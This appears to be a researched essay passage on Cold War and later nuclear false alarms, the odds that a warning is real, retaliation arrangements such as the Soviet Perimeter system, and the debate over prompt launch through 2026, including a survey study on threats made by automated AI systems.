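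The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD gave the all-clear after eight. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's flying command post had taken off without him.

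Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear unit had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also wanted to show that the system had worked.

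Nobody told Carter or Brown about the alarm while it lasted. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read this in the press and complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the complaint reasonable and wrote that he found American complacency about false alerts disturbing. But one advantage of leaving Carter out was that the only person who could order a launch never had to decide whether to believe the warning.

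### A failed chip, 3 June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June, a 46-cent circuit in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The table combines the timings in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, with those of Hart and Goldwater.

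| Time from first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number goes up, soon reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles from the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
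| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| Before 32 minutes | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | The bomber alert ends |

Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD almost at once, and NORAD's officers said they had no sign of a launch. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route from the other command posts' screens, so the officers could not see the numbers they were sending out. All the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack.

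The bomber crews started their engines whether or not anyone believed the warning. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explained that the Air Force used to keep some armed bombers in the air but now kept them on the ground, so they had to prepare for take-off on any missile warning, however unlikely it was to be real. This was a minor, reversible step with a low threshold for action.

Another automatic step, preparing the Pacific Command's flying command post for take-off, made less sense. Standing procedures required it when a threat assessment conference was called, but the Pentagon's duty officer had called this one partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. The command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

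Engineers added a program to catch the error if it came back, then ran the computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the new program missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". NORAD then gave its officers a display of their outgoing messages and stopped testing the lines with blank attack warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports before alerting the bombers. In July Brown reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence in the report.

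A famous story about Brzezinski probably belongs to the June alarm. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, and UPI (2019) accordingly puts the November 1979 alarm at 3 a.m. But the November alarm came during the working morning in Washington, while the June alarm came in the middle of the night. The faulty chip behind the June alarm also produced numbers like 2,200, and Odom wrote after that alarm that he had monitored the call and found it "eerie".

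The story still depends on what Brzezinski told Gates. If that account has the order of the calls right, Brzezinski, the president's closest security adviser, believed the warning for some minutes after the duty officers had begun to dismiss it.

### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the satellite control bunker south of Moscow. Sirens sounded, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. By some accounts, it also automatically passed the alarm to higher headquarters, where officers wanted Petrov's assessment.

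Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that he had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, not five, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the operators watching its pictures could not see any missiles. He also admitted that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Soviet radars could check the report only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, many minutes later, and they never detected any. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

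Petrov kept a false report of an attack from reaching his superiors with his endorsement, at a time when they might have had a quarter of an hour to act on it. The evidence does not support the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and no good evidence shows that the alarm reached Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, while it was unresolved. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement fits the Soviet practice of looking for radar confirmation.

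### A research rocket, 25 January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar near Murmansk detected it. The rocket was bigger than those the scientists had launched before, and its early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers had to consider that a single missile might be meant to explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack.

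Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. In this case the sensor worked, and the false warning resulted from officials' failure to pass on the notice.

The warning activated the communications network that connects the nuclear briefcases of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Of the four alarms, this was the only one known to have reached a head of state, but it may not have been the most dangerous, because relations with the United States were fairly good and only one missile had appeared. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Some specialists suspect that he exaggerated the drama, and no public evidence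 shows that he considered firing.

In both American cases the error arose downstream of the sensors, so officers could immediately check the warning on their screens against the sensor data. In 1983 the satellite system mistook real sunlight for missiles, and in 1995 the radar tracked a real rocket that resembled a missile. Checking those reports took minutes, because someone had to wait for data from another sensor or watch more of the flight.

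### What a second sensor adds

The earlier example assumed one false satellite alarm a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of attack, which made a single alarm about 0.1 percent likely to be real. In general, if real alarms come at a rate *r* and false ones at a rate *f*, the chance that a given alarm is real is

*r* / (*r* + *f*).

In the example, *r* is 0.001 and *f* is 1. A second sensor that always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 would cut *f* to 0.001, the same as *r*. An alarm that both sensors report would then be as likely to be real as false.

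That calculation holds only if the sensors err independently. If a shared fault makes them agree wrongly in 1 percent of false alarms, *f* is 0.01 and the chance that a warning from both sensors is real falls to about 9 percent. Over a thousand years, the two sensors would agree on ten false alarms and one real attack.

A crisis changes the result by changing *r*. Suppose leaders think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack during a month of high tension. False alarms still average one a year, or one-twelfth of an alarm per month.

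| Evidence | Chance the alarm is real, ordinary year | Chance the alarm is real, month of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 0.1% | 11% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 50% | 99% |
| Two sensors, shared fault in 1% of false alarms | 9% | 92% |

The bottom row is worrying because the same two reports that a president should probably disbelieve in an ordinary year would bring him close to the 95 percent threshold worked out earlier for firing missiles. The fault that produced them would be no rarer or easier to spot. The calculation uses leaders' own estimate of the chance of an attack, so frightened leaders could reach 92 percent by overestimating it. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, since both sides move forces and change their routines, and leaders who ignored this would be too confident that a warning was real.

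A second sensor that detects nothing gives much better protection. If it would miss one real attack in 100, the lack of a detection cuts the chance that the satellite's alarm is real to one in 100,000 in an ordinary year, and to about 0.1 percent even in the crisis. The American alarms ended because other sensors detected nothing. So did one in June 1978, when a radar that normally detects missiles late in their flight reported an attack that no earlier sensor had detected. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, judged an attack very unlikely from the beginning for that reason, and the conference ended after seven minutes when a computer mistake was discovered. Petrov could not draw this conclusion from the radars, because at that point they would not have detected a real attack either.

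A shared fault is easy to mistake for independent confirmation. In November 1979, four command centres showed the same false warning at once because all four were displaying the output of NORAD's computers. Their agreement was therefore almost no evidence that missiles were in the air, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that it made the warning look like more than a local glitch.

Evidence from outside the warning system can matter as much as sensor data. In October 1960, when the new radar in Greenland reported dozens of missiles, Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which gave reason to doubt the report. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Low tension in 1979 likewise made officers sceptical from the start. Petrov had less such reassurance. Three weeks before his alarm, a Soviet fighter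 had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack.

### Reliability or luck?

Brown called the outcome of the November alarm reassuring, and after the June alarms he told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. An opinion article in Warrior Maven cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

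Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts gave this kind of optimism a theoretical basis. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are much rarer than the hazards would suggest. They found that such organizations put safety first, train constantly, duplicate important equipment and people, and let those closest to a problem act on it. Much of this applies to the warning system. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that in the October 1979 alarm, the radar indicated a submarine missile with high confidence, and procedure required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers spent minutes considering the alarm, which turned out to be false.

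The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed the optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Safeguards in such a system can fail together, because a backup may depend on the same faulty part as the thing it backs up. Each added safeguard is also another part that can go wrong or confuse people. The conference on 3 June, which led to an aircraft taking off after the all-clear, is a small example.

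Sagan also doubted that the military learned from its mistakes. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A simulated attack had been running on their equipment when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the warning was false when no explosion followed. In 1979 test data again got into the live warning system. Officials blamed first a tape and then a chip, but Sagan thought the design of the command system was at fault. A memorandum in Brzezinski's files, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, opposed an outside study of NORAD because it could lead to "debates we cannot win".

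His strongest point is that a false alarm might coincide with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and officers might then send up the bombers. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might start a chain reaction if they saw the American alert on their own screens. An official answered that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

People caught every alarm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each alarm had the same chance of getting past the officers, 147 evaluated threats without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance was below about 2 percent. The four that led to threat assessment conferences, taken alone, would show only that it was below about 53 percent. None of them tested an American president. Because nearly all of them came in calm periods, the record is good evidence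 that officers will catch a computer fault in peacetime, but very little evidence that leaders will reject a false warning in a crisis.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it believes a false alarm. They treated false alarms as random events with a certain average rate, and used a fault tree, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong, to trace how an alarm could lead to a decision to launch. They took some of the numbers from the historical record of alarms, but had to use wide ranges for others, such as the chance that leaders would launch.

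One version of the model assumes that leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and the other assumes that they might do so only during a crisis. Across both versions, the ranges for the yearly probability extend from about 0.001 percent to about 7 percent.

The top of that range, 7 percent a year, is hard to reconcile with history, because it would leave only about a 5 percent chance of getting through forty years without such a war. At 1 percent a year the chance would be about 67 percent, so the absence of a war does not distinguish a 1 percent risk from one a thousand times smaller. More records of false alarms would not narrow the range much, because most of the uncertainty is about what a leader would do with an alarm that no subordinate had been able to dismiss.

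## Retaliating late instead of deciding early, 1960–1985

A leader who doubts a warning can wait if the country will still be able to retaliate afterwards. That ability reduces *M*, the term in the action threshold for the loss from waiting during a real attack. From 1960 the nuclear powers spent heavily on securing it. They hid missiles at sea, put commanders in the air and installed sensors to report nuclear explosions. British prime ministers left sealed instructions for their submarine captains, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send the order to retaliate after the country's leaders were dead.

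### Missiles at sea

In November 1960 the American submarine *George Washington* left port with sixteen Polaris nuclear missiles. By 1967 the Navy had 41 such submarines. A president who distrusted an alarm could wait hours or weeks before deciding whether to launch their missiles, because the Soviet navy was unlikely to find most of the boats on patrol.

Submarines gave leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate, but they were expensive. Each American boat had two full crews, who took turns at sea, and Britain needed four submarines to be sure of having one on patrol. Submarines were also hard to communicate with. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged crew had to trail an antenna near the surface and receive short messages slowly. The crew seldom replied, because a transmission could give away the boat's position. The missiles had no lock controlled from outside the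 boat, so the Navy had to trust the officers on board not to launch without orders.

Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, which limited what a late response could achieve. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, cites an estimate that American submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value without the silo missiles. But critics of SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, argued that a president who had lost the silo missiles could hit Soviet cities but not Soviet silos, and would hold back because the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. Given the same warning time, a president who only wanted to be able to punish an attack could therefore wait, while one who wanted to destroy the remaining Soviet missiles had a reason to fire early.

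### Command posts in the air

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. In November 1963 McNamara suggested a command centre 3,500 feet below the Pentagon, with tunnels to the White House. According to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), the centre was meant to withstand several direct hits by weapons of 200 to 300 megatons. The government never built it, partly because the Joint Chiefs thought it too small.

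Strategic Air Command had already chosen to rely on a moving command post instead. From February 1961 until July 1990 it always had one in the air, code-named Looking Glass, with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. From 1967 airborne crews could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The Air Force also had rockets that could broadcast a recorded launch order to forces below them, an idea the Soviet Union later used in Perimeter.

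Looking Glass required aircraft, crews and generals around the clock for 29 years. It kept a general in contact with the missiles, but to fire them he still needed an order from the president or a successor, or the kind of advance authority Eisenhower had given. The president's own flying command post waited on the ground and could take off without him, as it did in November 1979.

### The bomb alarm

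The bomb alarm that the National Security Council's planning board wanted in 1960 was operating within about two years. Western Union, the telegraph company, installed optical sensors on poles around roughly a hundred cities and bases, usually three to a site and several miles from the likely target. A sensor that detected the distinctive double flash of a nuclear explosion sent a signal before the blast reached it, and a light on a map in the command posts turned red.

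The hardware was simple and fairly cheap. It gave a president much better evidence than radar, but only after the first bombs had gone off, so it was useful only to a country that could wait until then to respond. It also depended on commercial telegraph lines. During the blackout in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, the lights for the region should have turned yellow to show a lost connection. By later accounts, faulty circuits turned two of them red, as if an attack had caused the blackout. A civilian emergency centre went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not. Satellites eventually took over the job of detecting explosions.

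### Letters of last resort

British missile submarines have been on continuous patrol since 1969. Each new prime minister handwrites the same letter to the commander of each boat, and the crew locks it in a safe. The commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

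When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so their contents are unknown. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and joining an ally's forces. The last two give the commander some freedom, but if the letter orders or forbids retaliation, he only has to establish that the government is gone.

The arrangement costs almost nothing beyond the submarines, but the prime minister gives up some control, because the letter must be written before anyone knows the cause of the war or perhaps even the attacker. The crew must also be able to fire without a code from shore, since after such an attack there might be nobody to send one. However, the prime minister can think about the letter for days and does not have to decide anything when a warning comes in.

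### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet leaders had less usable warning than American ones. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, and that satellites could confirm an attack but did not add much time for a decision. Even so, in the late 1960s a government commission rejected launch on warning in favour of riding out an attack. This suggests that warning time alone does not determine whether a country adopts launch on warning.

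The Soviet military also set a lower requirement for what its surviving missiles had to destroy. One document that Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet planners worried instead that the launch order might never reach the surviving launchers.

Podvig's account relies on documents, memoirs and interviews, and an earlier book he edited does not fully agree with it. One of its chapters, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), counted launch on warning among the main Soviet options. The sources agree better on the sequence for retaliating without the leaders:

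1. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff connects the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. In a severe crisis the leader can begin the process without an alarm.
2. The leaders send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command connects the links they need. It also gives a reserve command post conditional authority to retaliate.
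3. The General Staff waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which seismic and other sensors would detect. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate, and they may decide not to.
4. If there have been explosions, and the reserve post has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post, it can issue the launch order itself.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their local crews.

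Perimeter was the name of the command rockets and their control post, though people often use it for the whole sequence. Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Strategic Rocket Forces was responsible for making it work. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" in an article about him and dates its entry into service to 1985.

American intelligence observed a Soviet missile test on 13 November 1984 but did not understand it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes two missiles launched forty minutes apart. The General Staff sent part of the unlocking code to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site near the Volga. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. Blair learned the test's purpose from Russians who had designed and operated the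 system, and American officials confirmed key details.

### How automatic was it?

The main dispute is about step 4. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. On that description, the equipment would have detected that the conditions were met, and the crew would have been there to operate it.

In later accounts, the crew has a real choice. Daily Kos (2009) published a description of three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had to check whether the leaders had switched the system on, whether all contact with them had been lost, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, the officers had the power to launch. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a similar crew. Yarynich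 told him that an officer in that bunker might well refuse, and that he himself would not have launched.

Soviet designers considered a version without this choice. According to the 2001 chapter, leaders in the original plan would switch the system on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The designers' superiors rejected it because the order to stop might not get through. Podvig also concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated automatically, although he says outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

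On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that the system could not start a nuclear war by itself, but that evidence comes largely from people who worked on it, and the operating instructions are still secret. Some of the confusion probably arises because the last step was automatic. Once the command rockets were in the air, missiles could launch even if their crews were dead or unwilling.

### A restraint on Soviet leaders

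Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another veteran of the Soviet weapons programme, defended Perimeter as a way of preventing a hasty launch. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which both men say the system was never a traditional doomsday machine. Zheleznyakov thought it would calm the "hotheads" who might otherwise press for firing on an uncertain warning. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* excerpts the same article, in which Yarynich says the system removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

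A reliable reserve command post raises the action threshold, the probability that a warning is real above which a leader should launch. Suppose a mistaken launch does 100 units of harm and losing all ability to retaliate does 50. A leader who expects an attack to cut off every order should launch if the warning is more than 67 percent likely to be real, since 100/150 is 0.67. If a reserve command post would get the order through nine times out of ten, the expected harm from waiting during a real attack falls to 5, and the threshold rises to about 95 percent. The preliminary command has a much lower threshold because it fires nothing, so Soviet leaders could respond to an uncertain warning without launching, as American leaders could by sending up their bombers.

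This is a good argument, but it assumes that the leaders trusted the system. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov also made it publicly more than twenty years after the design work, and no document described here shows that the Politburo funded Perimeter to restrain itself. Brezhnev, at least, may not have needed restraining. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which officers told him that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

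### False conditions and junior officers

Perimeter's conditions are much harder to meet by accident than those for a radar warning. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion could trigger the system. A single explosion in Moscow could meet both conditions the reserve post had to check, because it could shake the seismic sensors, kill the leaders and cut the lines to the General Staff. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated one explosion as an accident and held back. If it had killed them, the officers in the bunker would have had to make that judgement knowing far less.

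Communication lines could also fail without an attack. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost its lines to NORAD and to the warning radar in Greenland at the same moment, and ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. A bomber already flying near Greenland reported that the radar station was intact. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

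Perimeter stayed off in peacetime, which protected against such accidents, but leaders would have switched it on in a crisis, when accidents and misunderstandings are most likely. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system also shut itself down if the General Staff could still be reached and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack. If the General Staff could not be reached, authority went to whoever was on duty in the bunker, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer.

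Blair thought the Soviet system closely resembled American predelegation, which also applied after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. The United States used less machinery and spread the authority among more people. These were senior commanders with staffs and some information of their own, while the Soviet officers had a checklist and a few instruments. The Soviet officers were probably less likely than an American general to misjudge a political situation and launch, but also less able to notice that something was wrong with the evidence.

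Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that machines following fixed rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, and a nuclear war would be new to everyone. They expect the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept the risk of relying on such machines, though the Soviet Union had this fear and still kept people in the bunker.

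### What happens if nobody acts

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine | A valid order by radio | The crew | The missiles stay on board and remain usable |
| Looking Glass | A valid order, or advance authority after contact is lost | The general and crew on board | The missiles stay in their silos |
| Bomb alarm | The flash of a nuclear explosion | Leaders, who receive the report | No missile is fired |
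| Letter of last resort | The commander's conclusion that the government is gone | The commander, following the letter | No retaliation |
| Perimeter, on most accounts | Activation, nuclear explosions and lost contact | Duty officers in the bunker | No retaliation |
| Perimeter, rejected automatic plan | Activation, then no order to stop | The equipment | The missiles launch |

The rejected Soviet plan is the only one in the table with launch as its default. The American scheme that gave the president only a veto over the flying crews had the same default. This default allows retaliation even if leaders die before they can act, but it also lets a launch go ahead if a broken radio link prevents living leaders from stopping it.

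### Are automated threats more credible?

Like Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter was secret and so could not deter a planner who had never heard of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which jokes about the same flaw in a fictional Soviet device. When a reporter described the real system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, he said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The designers also argued that Perimeter could make Soviet leaders feel safer about waiting, which did not depend on Washington knowing about the system.

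Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used survey experiments in Britain to test whether an openly automated threat would frighten an enemy more than one under human control. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read an explicit nuclear threat, which had two versions. In one, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch at least one nuclear weapon if it detected a NATO attack. Members of the public saw one version, chosen at random, and members of Parliament saw both in random order.

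The table gives the effect of automation compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
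| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

The first survey stated that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later two surveys, which made them harder tests. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automation did. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, automated or not.

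Automation made the politicians less willing to defy Putin, which is puzzling because it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down to a machine. The result is suggestive at best, because the study had 117 respondents and used an invented crisis.

The experiment is also weak evidence about Perimeter. Respondents read that Western intelligence had confirmed the system in the experiment was on, and that it would respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Perimeter was secret and would have responded to a nuclear attack. Most people would find that threat believable whether or not a computer carried it out. Podvig reports that Soviet officials did discuss something closer to the experiment in the 1980s. They considered switching on an automatic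 mode during a period of danger and telling the adversary, but the idea did not win enough support among the leadership.

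## The dispute over prompt launch since 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the last thirty years of the Cold War making sure they could retaliate after an attack. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a surprise attack from Moscow seemed much less likely. Yet the United States still keeps about 400 warheads on alert in 400 silos, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, and a president can launch them before an incoming attack lands.

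### Bombers, targets and the law

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. Crews unloaded the bombers and put the weapons in storage. Eight days later Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev stood down his own bombers and about 500 missiles.

Taking the bombers off alert made an accident less likely, but it also removed the safest response to a doubtful warning, which was to send up the bombers and call them back later. After 1991 the United States would have needed many hours to load them, while the newer Minutemen stayed ready to launch within minutes. Cost was probably one reason for keeping missiles rather than bombers on alert, since bombers on alert tie up aircraft and crews who could be training, while two officers in a bunker can look after ten missiles.

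In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The Minuteman III needs a target in its computer, so the Air Force gave it coordinates in the open ocean. Crews could restore the wartime targets within minutes as part of a launch. Neither government could check whether the other had complied. Detargeting helps if a missile launches by itself, because the warhead should fall in the sea, but it doesn't help if a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, because the order specifies which targets to use.

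De-alerting goes further by physically changing the missiles so that launching them takes hours or days. As a candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush came close to endorsing it when he said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". He left the Minuteman force on alert during his eight years as president. Barack Obama also criticized high alert as a candidate but kept the missiles on alert as president.

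The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Reviews, its formal statements of nuclear policy, changed little. Obama's 2010 review kept nearly all silo missiles on alert. In 2013 he told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack (in the American sense, which requires only a warning) but to plan less around it, because a surprise disarming attack was so unlikely. Donald Trump's officials rejected de-alerting in 2018. In 2022 Joe Biden's officials denied that the missiles were on a "hair trigger". They wrote that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, which was much the same position as in Reagan's 1981 directive.

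Congress has also made de-alerting harder. For about a decade, annual defence acts have repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of the silo missiles or to cut their number below 400, with exceptions for maintenance and safety. Legislators from states with missile bases have been among the missiles' most persistent defenders. The spending bans do not require a president to launch on warning or prevent one from planning to wait.

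In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) attribute the posture's survival mainly to the short warning time. But that time limit applies only to a government that wants to fire its silo missiles before they are hit. Money, law and a reluctance to give up an option helped keep that aim in place after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The United States, Russia and China in late 2026

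In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). By August he was leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites a news report that he wanted less emphasis on damage limitation (destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them). That change would weaken one of the original reasons for wanting fast missiles. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Nuclear Review Draws Scrutiny Over Expanded Options* describes the review as still under way and focused on giving the president more ways to respond to escalation.

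Colby also considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, prompt launch prepares the United States for one of the less likely wars. Its supporters can answer that such a war is unlikely partly because of that preparation.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, lists the circumstances in which he may use nuclear weapons. One is reliable information of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. Another is reliable information of a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that have crossed the Russian border. The doctrine therefore allows launch on warning but does not require it, and it does not state how many missiles are ready to fire.

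China has moved furthest towards prompt launch. For decades it relied on a small force and was thought to store most of its warheads apart from the missiles. In a 2015 white paper, the government said it would improve its early warning and its ability to react quickly. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, the American general Gebara (2026) described a shift towards "a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". He cited a Pentagon report that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles. American officials have a reason to emphasize the threat, and China has not published its launch procedures, but the silos and the white paper are consistent with his description.

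China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It could argue that a launch on warning keeps that promise, since the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would have broken the promise without knowing it.

The Chinese case also counts against the idea that short warning time alone produces these policies. For decades, American missiles could reach China in about half an hour, and China planned to ride out an attack. The flight time did not shorten, but China built silos that an enemy could locate and acquired the sensors to warn of an attack on them.

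Diplomacy on prompt launch has been slow. Since 1998 India has introduced a United Nations resolution calling for de-alerting and detargeting, and its delegate recommended it again in autumn 2026, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. The United States and China have discussed regularly notifying each other of missile tests, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that China reportedly gave little notice of a submarine missile test in July 2026.

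### What each side would change or keep

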